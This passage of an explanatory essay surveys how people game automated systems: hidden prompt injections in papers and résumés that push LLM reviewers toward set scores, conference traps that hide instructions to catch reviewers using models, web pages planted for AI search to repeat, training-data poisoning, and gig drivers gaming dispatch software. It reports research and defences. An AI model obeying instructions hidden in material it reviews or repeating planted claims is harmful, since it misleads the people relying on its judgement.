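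It is much harder to say how common or useful hidden text is in résumés. Most published figures come from surveys by recruitment software companies, which benefit if employers worry about cheating. Counts may also combine hidden keywords with hidden instructions. Long before language models, applicants hid keywords in white letters to satisfy software that searched for particular words. An instruction to rank the applicant first has no effect on a simple keyword search. An applicant who hides an instruction and gets an interview seldom knows whether a language model read the résumé, or whether she would have got the interview anyway.

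### How much the hidden text changes a score

In a controlled experiment, Keuper (2025), *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten language models review 1,000 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers three times: unaltered, with a short request for high scores in front of the text, and with a request for low scores. The table shows how often five of the models recommended at least a borderline acceptance. Human reviewers made that recommendation 43% of the time.

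| Model | Unaltered | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Most of these models already gave such high scores that a request for praise could hardly change the result. The column for low-score requests is a better measure of control, even though an author would have no reason to make one, because it shows two short sentences overriding everything in the paper. Llama barely responded to either request. It also gave scores that don't exist on the conference's scale in 56% of its reviews, and the other models that resisted gave invalid scores too. Keuper suggests that a model may be easier to manipulate if it follows instructions precisely.

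Hidden text works only if it reaches the model. Keuper found that ChatGPT's website and several conversion programs extracted the invisible text from a PDF along with the visible text. Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. The hidden text would therefore not have affected a careless reviewer who used that website, even though Gemini's models followed the same kind of request when Keuper gave it to them as text.

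Other experiments found smaller effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), hidden text raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden wording from real preprints on two rejected papers. GPT-4o's average rating for one rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and for the other it stayed at 8, though the researchers' own, more elaborate hidden text was generally effective. Again, the model's ratings were already high without the hidden text. Lin also reports that hidden prompts had no effect in his test when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments, so the reviewer's request matters too.

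*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests only papers that a model had rated below 8, which avoids the problem of high starting scores. Hidden text raised the scores of 76% of these papers with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, it raised the scores of only 9.5% and brought fewer than 2% of the papers to 8 or more. This suggests that some newer models resist simple requests much better, though Gemini 3 Flash did no better than its predecessor. The results also depend heavily on the papers. With GPT-4o-mini, scores rose for 96% of low-rated papers from one conference but 26% of those from another.

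Filters that look for hidden instructions have not worked well against carefully written ones. *SafeReview* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf filter against its strongest attack. At the recommended setting, the filter missed 88% of the altered papers and wrongly flagged almost 11% of the innocent ones. If ten papers in 1,000 contained such text, the filter would catch about one of them and wrongly flag about 105 of the other 990. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to about 8% but raised the share of missed attacks to 91%.

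A more promising defence is to change how the model arrives at a score. *RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a system that makes many small judgements, each tied to something specific in the paper under review, before it gives an overall rating. A hidden instruction moved its average rating by 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for the other systems in the test. But the researchers tested only one wording of the instruction, and an author who knew about the defence might write a more effective one. Using many small criteria may also make the score easier to game, since an author who knows the criteria can write to meet each one, much as Perelman did with e-rater.

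### Conferences that forbid hidden text and use it

The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, learned about the hidden prompts after they had chosen the papers for 2025. They declared in ICML's *Publication Ethics* that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to use language models. They compared it to bribing a reviewer who isn't allowed to take bribes. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not remove the papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably already booked their travel. A KAIST professor told Nikkei of plans to withdraw a paper due to appear there.

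The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject all submissions by everyone who co-wrote the paper, including those who did not know about the attempt. This gives every author a reason to check the final file, but it can also punish someone for what a co-author hid from them.

ICML's organisers then used hidden text themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in its PDF to include both in the review. With about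 14 billion possible pairs, a reviewer is extremely unlikely to include the right two by chance.

The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken that agreement.

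The true number of violations is probably higher. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but the trap mainly catches people who paste the model's answer without changing it. The trap was also public knowledge for almost all of the review period, and Agarwal and colleagues admit it is not difficult to get around. So many reviewers fell for it anyway, which suggests they hardly looked at what they were submitting.

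NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did something similar in 2026 and met more resistance. Its hidden instructions asked for telltale phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four of her papers. A person might well write the phrases the article quotes, so finding one in a review would be much weaker evidence of AI use than finding ICML's random pair. The organisers declined to discuss the details.

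Another reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the hidden text when he converted the PDFs to Word documents. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the first paper. He withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. The organisers have told reviewers who write to them not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who don't ask might still penalise them. Auer also objects that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

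### Whether hidden praise only traps lazy reviewers

A Waseda professor who co-authored one of the preprints told Nikkei that the hidden prompt was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". This defence has some force, because human readers do not see the prompt, so it can only influence a review in which a language model played a part. Authors may also feel that nobody else will protect them. One told the Blog of the APA that a reviewer who seemed to have used a language model recommended rejection and then stopped responding. The editors did not replace that reviewer, although the other two leaned towards acceptance.

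But prompts that ask for praise don't fit the claim that they were meant to expose lazy reviewers. An author who wants to do that can ask the model to include an odd phrase, as ICML did, and report the review that contains it. A request for praise makes the lazy review favourable without exposing the reviewer, so the author gains only if the reviewer isn't caught. ICML drew this distinction in 2025, when it called hidden text for detecting language models acceptable. Its broader ban on prompt injection in 2026 may leave authors less room to use such text themselves.

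Keuper's results also weaken the idea that authors need hidden praise to defend themselves. Even without hidden text, most of the models that followed the conference's scoring rules were far more generous than human reviewers, so a lazy reviewer who relied on one would usually have helped the author. The APA blog's example is an exception, and Lin's test suggests one reason, which is that a reviewer can ask a model for criticism. Hidden praise may not work when a reviewer does that, either.

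Hidden text also harms other authors. Suppose three reviewers would give a paper 5, 5 and 6, and hidden text raises one of the 5s to an 8. The average rises from 5.3 to 6.3, which could take a conference place from a paper whose authors hid nothing. The text can also mislead a conscientious reviewer who uses a language model to understand a difficult paper, which about half of ICML's policy framework permits.

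## Web pages planted for AI search to repeat

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and anyone can put up a web page. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot can therefore publish a false statement openly and wait for the chatbot to find it. This differs from hiding a request for praise in a paper, which gives a language model an instruction. People plant false statements to gain customers, money or political influence, and they mislead the chatbot's user, who often never sees the page.

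### From search results to an answer

A chatbot with web search typically answers a question in four steps:

1. The language model decides whether to search or to answer from what it learned in training.
2. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The software copies text from a few of these pages into the model's context window.
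4. The model condenses this text into a single answer, often with links.

Someone reading an ordinary list of search results can see when the only site praising a company is the company's own. A chatbot's summary tends to leave this out, and it can be worded just as confidently whether it draws on one page or fifty independent ones.

A planted page is most likely to be repeated when few other pages address the question. Suppose that *n* honest pages address it, an attacker plants one more, and the software picks five at random. If *n* is four or less, the planted page is certain to be picked. Otherwise its chance is 5 / (*n* + 1), which is 5% when there are 99 honest pages, and if it is picked, the model also reads four honest pages. When there are no honest pages, the planted page is the model's only source. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking at random, so an attacker can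 improve these odds, but outranking the honest pages is still easier when there are few of them.

Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a data void, a term that Golebiewski and boyd introduced in their work on search engines. An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a name. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a made-up product called Ulvexa is safe for children. Only the attacker has written about Ulvexa, so the chatbot can find only the attacker's pages.

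The attacker also needs people to ask the question. *Data-Void Exploits* does not analyze this step but mentions how it has worked before. After mass shootings, for example, people spread the phrase "crisis actors" so that others would look it up and find pages claiming that the victims were fake.

### The hot-dog champion

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, heard from a specialist in search rankings that people were influencing chatbots' answers with ordinary blog posts. He tested this by writing an article for his own website, which gets little traffic. He ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, cited a South Dakota contest that never took place, and put himself first. He filled the other places with real reporters, with their permission, and people he had invented.

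In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours. On Google, they appeared in the AI Overview, a summary above the search results. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini repeated the claims too, and says the work took about 20 minutes. It also says the topic was easy to dominate because Google's data showed no search interest in it.

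Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. But he had also made up traffic police famous for hula-hooping, and when his interviewer looked them up, an AI Overview described a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named him as champion. The topic was no longer a void by then. Germain thinks the AI kept naming him mainly because his claim was on several sites, including the BBC's, where his own article called it false.

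Germain's test shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. A chatbot might also treat a claim about medicine more cautiously than a joke about hot dogs. However, Germain found real examples on serious subjects. In one, answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that the product's maker had put online.

### The trade in AI recommendations

Businesses have long paid specialists to raise their pages in search rankings. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named the AI version of this work generative engine optimisation in their 2023 paper *GEO*. They rewrote web pages and measured how prominently an AI system used each page in its answer. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's prominence by up to about 40%, while adding many keywords did little. The models and search systems have since changed, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

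Statistics and references are proxies for reliability. A company that adds correct figures to its page is like a student who reads the marking scheme and includes the required evidence. Publishing a list of the ten best accounting programs with the company's own program first is closer to an exploit, because the list looks like an independent comparison. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such self-promoting lists in about 44% of its answers about the best product in a category, but he does not name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

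Companies also plant material on other people's sites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a report by 404 Media, a technology news site, about companies that use Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. A planted recommendation on Reddit appears to come from an ordinary customer, so neither a model nor a reader can easily identify it as advertising.

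It is hard to tell how well this works. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. That figure is the best result, not the average, and a marketing agency benefits if clients think AI answers are easy to influence. Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. Suppose a brand appears in half of all answers regardless of what anyone does. If an agency checks once before its work and once after, there is a one in four chance that the brand is missing the first time and present the second, and the client would pay for a result that was due to luck.

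Academic researchers have begun to test planted pages under controlled conditions. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses manipulated sources for 44 tasks, with six kinds of attack for each. The background facts in these sources are correct, and only the main claim about whatever the attacker wants to promote is false. A user who checked a few of the background facts would therefore find them true.

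In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forged page can do harm even when good pages are available. They gave AI search agents questions that require facts from several documents, and added a forged document to the search results. An attacking model wrote the forgeries and revised its methods based on what had worked.

On one set of questions, five models gave the right answer 88% to 93% of the time without the forgery. In the first round of attacks, this fell to between 11% and 45%. A cruder attack, which only swapped facts, lowered accuracy to between 67% and 85%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did worst, gave the forged answer in 24% of cases and neither the forged nor the right answer in another 65%. Those other failures could also serve an attacker who only wants to keep people from learning something.

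The researchers then described the first round's methods in the agents' system prompts, and the attacker adapted again. GLM-5.1 recovered from 30% to 78%, but none of the other four gained more than eight points. These results show that an attacker doesn't need a data void once a forged page is among the search results. But Wang, Liu and colleagues put the page there themselves. A real attacker would first have to outrank the honest pages, which a void makes easy.

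### Shops that may not exist

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, tested how three chatbots answer shopping questions. It worked with Gauge, which analyses AI search, and asked about 151 brands, including Birkenstock and Lululemon. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

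About 9% of all answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its answers that contained one. It produced roughly 180 of the 610 or so such answers, which implies that the other two chatbots warned in only about 3% of theirs.

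These figures don't show how often someone deliberately manipulated a chatbot. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) explains that Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web domains it checked as risky, but 367 of those were merely inactive. A fraudster could register an inactive address later, but nobody is using it to cheat shoppers now. Podqi also wrote the questions, so its percentages may not match what real shoppers see. It sells protection against fake shops, which gives it a reason to classify more sites as risky.

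Language models can also give wrong web addresses when nobody has planted a page. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked models for the login pages of 50 brands. The models gave 97 domains, and 33 did not belong to the right brand. Of these, 28 were unregistered or inactive and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft identified none of them as an active phishing site. Netcraft may have tested the models without web search, in which case no planted page could have caused the errors.

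The pattern of Podqi's results suggests that data voids matter. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that risky sites came up about half as often for well-known brands as for lesser-known ones. Risky sites were most common in answers about regional shops and international delivery, 16% of which contained one, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Sometimes the chatbot named a regional shop for a brand that had none in that country. A brand seldom publishes a page saying it has no Dutch shop, but a fraudster may well publish one that claims to be that shop.

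Fraudsters clearly did exploit a void in the case of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. It went into administration in January 2026, another retailer absorbed it, and its official website disappeared. People kept looking for its products, so scammers didn't need to create interest, as the inventor of Ulvexa did. They put up copies of the old shop. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT recommended such copies to people who asked for the brand's popular bags.

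OpenAI told reporters that it was strengthening its safeguards against fraudulent shops. Google acknowledged that Gemini makes mistakes and said it provides links so users can check its answers, but Germain says that users of AI search rarely follow them. In this case, the link may also lead to the fake shop itself, which can look genuine.

### The Pravda network

A network of websites called Pravda republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that the network had 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites; one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing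 for AI systems instead of people, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one was written to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

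Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results a month later. Researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited Pravda, and four of those used it to support a false claim.

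| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ far more on false claims than on links, partly because NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation. Some of those prompts told the chatbot to ignore its safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. Its 34% is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The 5% is not a general rate either, because it comes from a single day and a narrow set of questions.

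Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links mainly to data voids, in this case narrow topics that the network had covered and reputable news organisations mostly had not. Three of their questions concerned widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

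This finding concerns why Pravda's pages reach the chatbots, not why someone published them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, also considers the voids compatible with the trend NewsGuard described.

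The links also don't explain most of the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues recorded. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited Pravda. It could have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues note in an appendix that the chatbots decided whether to search, so some answers may not have used the web. If grooming had changed what a model learned in training, the model might repeat a claim without any link, and the claim wouldn't show up in a count of links.

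Blocking the network's sites would help only temporarily, because it keeps adding new domains and takes its material from elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues suggest filling the voids by supporting good reporting on neglected topics. They also suggest that search engines pass a warning to the chatbot when a query falls in a void. Google already shows people such warnings, though inconsistently.

### Material that a system keeps

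Users were feeding false or offensive material to chatbots before chatbots could search the web. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Some users organised to send it racist and abusive messages, and Tay was soon posting similar things to others. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked. Some of the worst posts were users' own words, which Tay would repeat on request, so it is unclear how much it had learned.

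Blocking users does not remove what a system has already learned from them. The operator has to find what it learned and retrain the system, or filter its output. When a chatbot looks up pages for each answer, the operator can drop a page from the search results and the next answer won't use it. But such a chatbot is also quicker to exploit. Germain's article took less than a day to work, whereas someone trying to influence a model's training may wait months for the next version and never learn whether the text was used.

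People can plant material in training data without owning a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how an attacker could automatically post comments on public discussion pages. AI developers' software later collects those comments along with the rest of the page. Drivers also influence a dispatch program through its training data when they coordinate their behaviour to change what it learns. Some planted material can reach chatbots through both training and search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and chatbots also look things up there.

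To remove planted material, operators need to know whether it reached the AI through training data or a web search. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have poisoned ChatGPT's training data with the fake Russell & Bromley shops. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found them through an ordinary web search, since the scammers were filling a gap that had opened only months earlier. One check would be to ask ChatGPT the same question with web search off. If it still recommended the fake shops, removing them from the search results would not be enough.

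## Drivers and couriers who game dispatch algorithms

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use software to decide which driver gets a job and what it pays. Most drivers are independent contractors who choose when to work and which jobs to take, so the companies influence them through pay and access to work. The software sets pay and assigns jobs partly based on drivers' behaviour, such as where they are and which jobs they turn down. Drivers who understand this can change their behaviour to get more work or higher pay, sometimes leaving passengers or other drivers worse off.

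### The signals drivers control

*Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, distinguishes algorithms that match workers with customers from those that monitor and control workers. Uber's app does both. *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'* (Researching Sociology @ LSE, 2016) describes how drivers could lose their accounts over low ratings and how surge pricing encouraged them to go to particular places without guaranteeing a fare.

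An Uber fare consists of a base cost, which depends on the trip's distance and duration, and a surge fee, which rises when there are too few drivers to meet demand. The fee is meant to attract more drivers and persuade some passengers to wait. Uber does not publish the formula.

Drivers can influence several of the signals such software uses:

| Signal | What the operator uses it to judge | How a driver can change it |
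|---|---|---|
| Being online | How many drivers are available | Switch the app off while waiting for work |
| Location | Who can reach the pickup soonest | Leave a phone closer to the pickup |
| Accepting or declining | Whether the pay is high enough | Decline a job and wait for a better offer |
| Cancelling | Whether a driver is reliable | Accept a job and drop it if a better one appears |

Platforms commonly penalise cancellations because a customer is already waiting. The three cases below use the other signals.

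### Switching off at Reagan National Airport

*Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) draws on interviews with Uber drivers and a study of their online forums. The drivers worked in New York and London, and the researchers analysed thousands of posts (Cotton, 2019, *Gig economy study*). Drivers tried to regain some independence, with tactics ranging from guessing how the system worked to gaming it. Zalmanson later told ABC News that some had coordinated online to avoid certain areas, which created a shortage of drivers and raised fares there.

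In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported, in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, that 120 to 150 drivers would wait in an airport car park for the evening rush. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then switched them back on when the fare was high enough. One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

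In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, Youn (2019) reports that Uber said this price manipulation was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards. Lyft said drivers who manipulated fares could lose their accounts.

Those safeguards may not have worked well. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, recorded Uber's price estimates from 31 May to 25 June, after the news reports. In the evenings, the surge fee for trips from the airport repeatedly jumped and fell, with no apparent connection to the number of seats on arriving planes. Several of the other 136 routes had similar patterns, including routes in Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. Schröder and colleagues think drivers probably caused these surges too, but the price data alone don't prove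 it because they don't show how many drivers were online.

### When it pays to go offline

Schröder and colleagues use a game with two drivers to explain when this works. Suppose the base fare is $10 and the surge fee can add up to $5. On average *D* customers want a ride, where *D* is between 1 and 2. If *S* drivers are online and *S* is less than *D*, the fare is:

10 + 5 × (*D* − *S*) / *D*

When both drivers are online, there is no surge, and they share the customers at a fare of $10. If both go offline, the fare rises to $15, and they come back and accept customers before the software lowers it. If only one goes offline, the fare rises by less, and the driver who stayed online is sure to get a customer. The other driver gets a ride only if there is a second customer. The table shows each driver's average earnings.

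| Average customers | Both stay online | Both go offline | One goes offline: driver who stays | One goes offline: driver who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $12.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $13.50 | $12.22 | $9.78 |

With 1.2 customers, both drivers would gain by going offline together, but each would do even better by staying online while the other goes offline. Both therefore stay online and the plan fails, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.6 customers, each driver does better by going offline only if the other does too, so they need to trust each other. With 1.8 customers, there is enough work that each driver does better by going offline whatever the other does.

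In a larger group, a few defectors don't ruin the plan. Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers. With their settings for quiet hours, the surge fee starts only when fewer than 60 idle drivers are online. If 150 drivers are waiting, the fee doesn't start until more than 90 go offline. If all but 15 go offline, the fee reaches three-quarters of its maximum, and the 15 who stayed get the first customers. A car park makes it easier to recruit enough drivers, because they can agree on a time face to face and may notice who isn't cooperating.

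One response to the reports from the airport was to limit the surge fee. In the two-driver example with 1.8 customers, a $2 limit would be enough to restore the prisoner's dilemma. But Schröder and colleagues expect such limits to be ineffective, and possibly counterproductive, where passengers quickly give up on expensive rides, presumably because fewer of them give up when the fare is capped. They suggest shared rides and better public transport instead, which would make drivers less sure of finding a customer after a surge.

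### Phones in trees

Amazon Flex is an app for people who deliver orders in their own cars. In 2020 it offered some immediate deliveries to the drivers nearest the pickup point. In the Chicago area, people hung phones in trees outside Amazon delivery stations and Amazon-owned Whole Foods stores. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* explains that drivers in the scheme synced their own phones with the ones in the trees and waited nearby. The system could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone by the door got an offer before a driver parked a block away. The group also ran software that constantly checked for new jobs.

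Boing Boing's *Amazon drivers hang phones in trees to game delivery software* (2020) adds that other drivers suspected a middleman of breaking Amazon's rules by charging for access to the routes. Using several phones may have been a way to spread the work over several accounts and avoid detection.

This group diverted deliveries, some worth as little as $15, from other drivers to its own. Unlike the drivers at the airport, it did not raise anyone's pay. The drivers who lost out noticed that work had become scarce, found the phones and complained to Amazon.

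In the week of Bloomberg's first report, drivers in several cities began getting offers while they were several miles from a Whole Foods, and a Tennessee driver who lived next to one stopped getting his usual morning offers. Amazon would not say whether it had changed anything. Someone familiar with the system told Bloomberg that a few lines of code could exclude phones right outside a shop, but that giving work to drivers further away would slow deliveries. When Amazon designed the system, it discussed spreading the work more widely but gave priority to speed.

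### Refusing to deliver for less than seven dollars

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered meals for DoorDash in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one courier declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, that urged couriers to refuse orders that paid less than $7. Levy declined about 99% of his offers. Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reported that the group had 40,000 members and that DoorDash's minimum pay was $3.

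DoorDash said couriers were free to decline offers but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries. It gave "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted at least 70% of offers and met other criteria. It also hid part of some large tips until after the delivery, which made it harder to pick the best jobs. DoorDash said this gave more couriers a chance at valuable orders. Some couriers used an old version of the app that showed the full amount, according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*.

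Vice also describes an informal test by a group of drivers. Those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour and $0.68 a mile, while those who declined low offers earned $21.15 an hour and $1.26 a mile. These figures imply the first group drove about 18 miles an hour and the second about 17. After subtracting car costs at the US tax authority's rate of 57.5 cents a mile, the first group kept about $1.90 an hour and the second about $11.50.

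The test lasted only about nine hours for each group, and Vice doesn't say how many drivers took part. The test also can't show that declining orders raises pay generally. A courier who refuses bad orders earns more per order even if the app never changes an offer, because someone else delivers the bad ones.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign's theory. In the model, the platform offers each order to a random idle courier and adds 25 cents every time someone declines. An order that starts at $4 needs 12 refusals to reach $7. If half of the idle couriers belong to the campaign, the chance of 12 refusals in a row is 1 in 4,096. Almost every order goes to a courier outside the campaign, who gets an average of 25 cents extra because of members' refusals. If nine in ten idle couriers belong to the campaign, 28% of orders reach $7.

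The campaign works much better when couriers are scarce. If each delivery takes half an hour and another order is always waiting, a courier completes two an hour. Members get $7 an order instead of $4, which adds $6 an hour, because nobody is available to undercut them. Sigg and colleagues therefore suggest that members work in shifts, so fewer compete for orders at once.

However, couriers often outnumber the jobs. Sigg's group cites a large Asian city where 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg that DoorDash also pays bonuses to new couriers, who don't know about the campaign. The organisers tried to enforce the $7 rule by suspending members who questioned it. One former moderator said she had suspended hundreds of people and later left because of the group's toxic atmosphere.

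### How drivers work out the rules

All three groups had to infer the rules from what happened on their phones. A courier can see that an offer was $4, but not what the next courier was offered for the same order. Levy and Kanelopoulos learned about the increases by talking with other drivers, including at gatherings in a casino. Uber drivers use group chats to check whether a surge shown on the map produces better fares, and Chinese drivers share information about temporary bonuses on WeChat, a messaging service. Research reported in Personnel Today found that drivers' stories in online communities encouraged and justified their resistance.

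Stories can also spread false theories. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* describes drivers who switched the app off and on at different times to confuse the algorithm. If this had no effect, and a driver's next offer were better than the last half the time anyway, about 50 of every 100 drivers who tried it would still get a better offer. If those 50 posted about it and the rest kept quiet because they assumed they had done it wrong, a drivers' forum would fill with apparent successes.

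Two drivers could test whether restarting the app affects their offers by waiting in the same place and tossing a coin each time to decide which of them restarts it. A large effect would show up over a few dozen offers. Few drivers do this, because each trial takes time they could spend earning, and the company may change the rule before they finish.

Even the belief behind #DeclineNow, that declining an offer makes it rise, is only partly confirmed. Many couriers have seen offers rise, and Sigg's group quotes the activist James Farrar, who reported that Deliveroo's offer for one job rose from £6.04 to £9.20 while he refused it for 90 minutes. This shows that an offer can rise, but not that it always does or that the increase is always 25 cents. Amy Lee, a DoorDash courier who runs a website about gig work, thinks declining works but complains that #DeclineNow presents its claims as facts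 without evidence.

### What a small group can teach a system

The airport drivers and the #DeclineNow couriers exploited rules that respond immediately to their behaviour. A group can also change what a system learns, for example by planting web pages for use in training. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group has to be. This reverses the usual question in strategic classification, because the people anticipate how the company will respond to their data.

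Suppose a freelance platform trains a program to label résumés with skills. A group makes up a share α of the people in the training data. Its members put the same unusual mark in their résumés, such as a rare punctuation character, and get the label "web developer" attached to them. They want the program to learn that anyone whose résumé has the mark is a web developer. Their success, *S*(α), is the share of all résumés that would get this label if somebody added the mark. If the program makes the best possible predictions from its training data:

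*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already have the mark. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label for such résumés, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always).

A small group needs a mark that hardly anyone else uses. With 100,000 résumés and a group of 100, α is 0.001. If Δ is 1 and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark, the formula guarantees success of at least 90%, because the group's 100 résumés far outnumber the roughly ten ordinary ones with the mark. If one ordinary résumé in 100 had it, there would be about 1,000, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

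Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group could control a language model's output by changing some of its training data. They used nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform and trained a small model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it reliably controlled the output by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés.

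Workers can rarely choose their own labels, so the researchers also tried changing only the text of résumés that already had the desired label. Changing about 10% of those résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole set, depending on the skill, was enough for the program to include the label among its predictions, though often not as the top one. The experiment tested how a model responds to altered data, not whether hundreds of freelancers would cooperate or whether a real platform would notice the mark.

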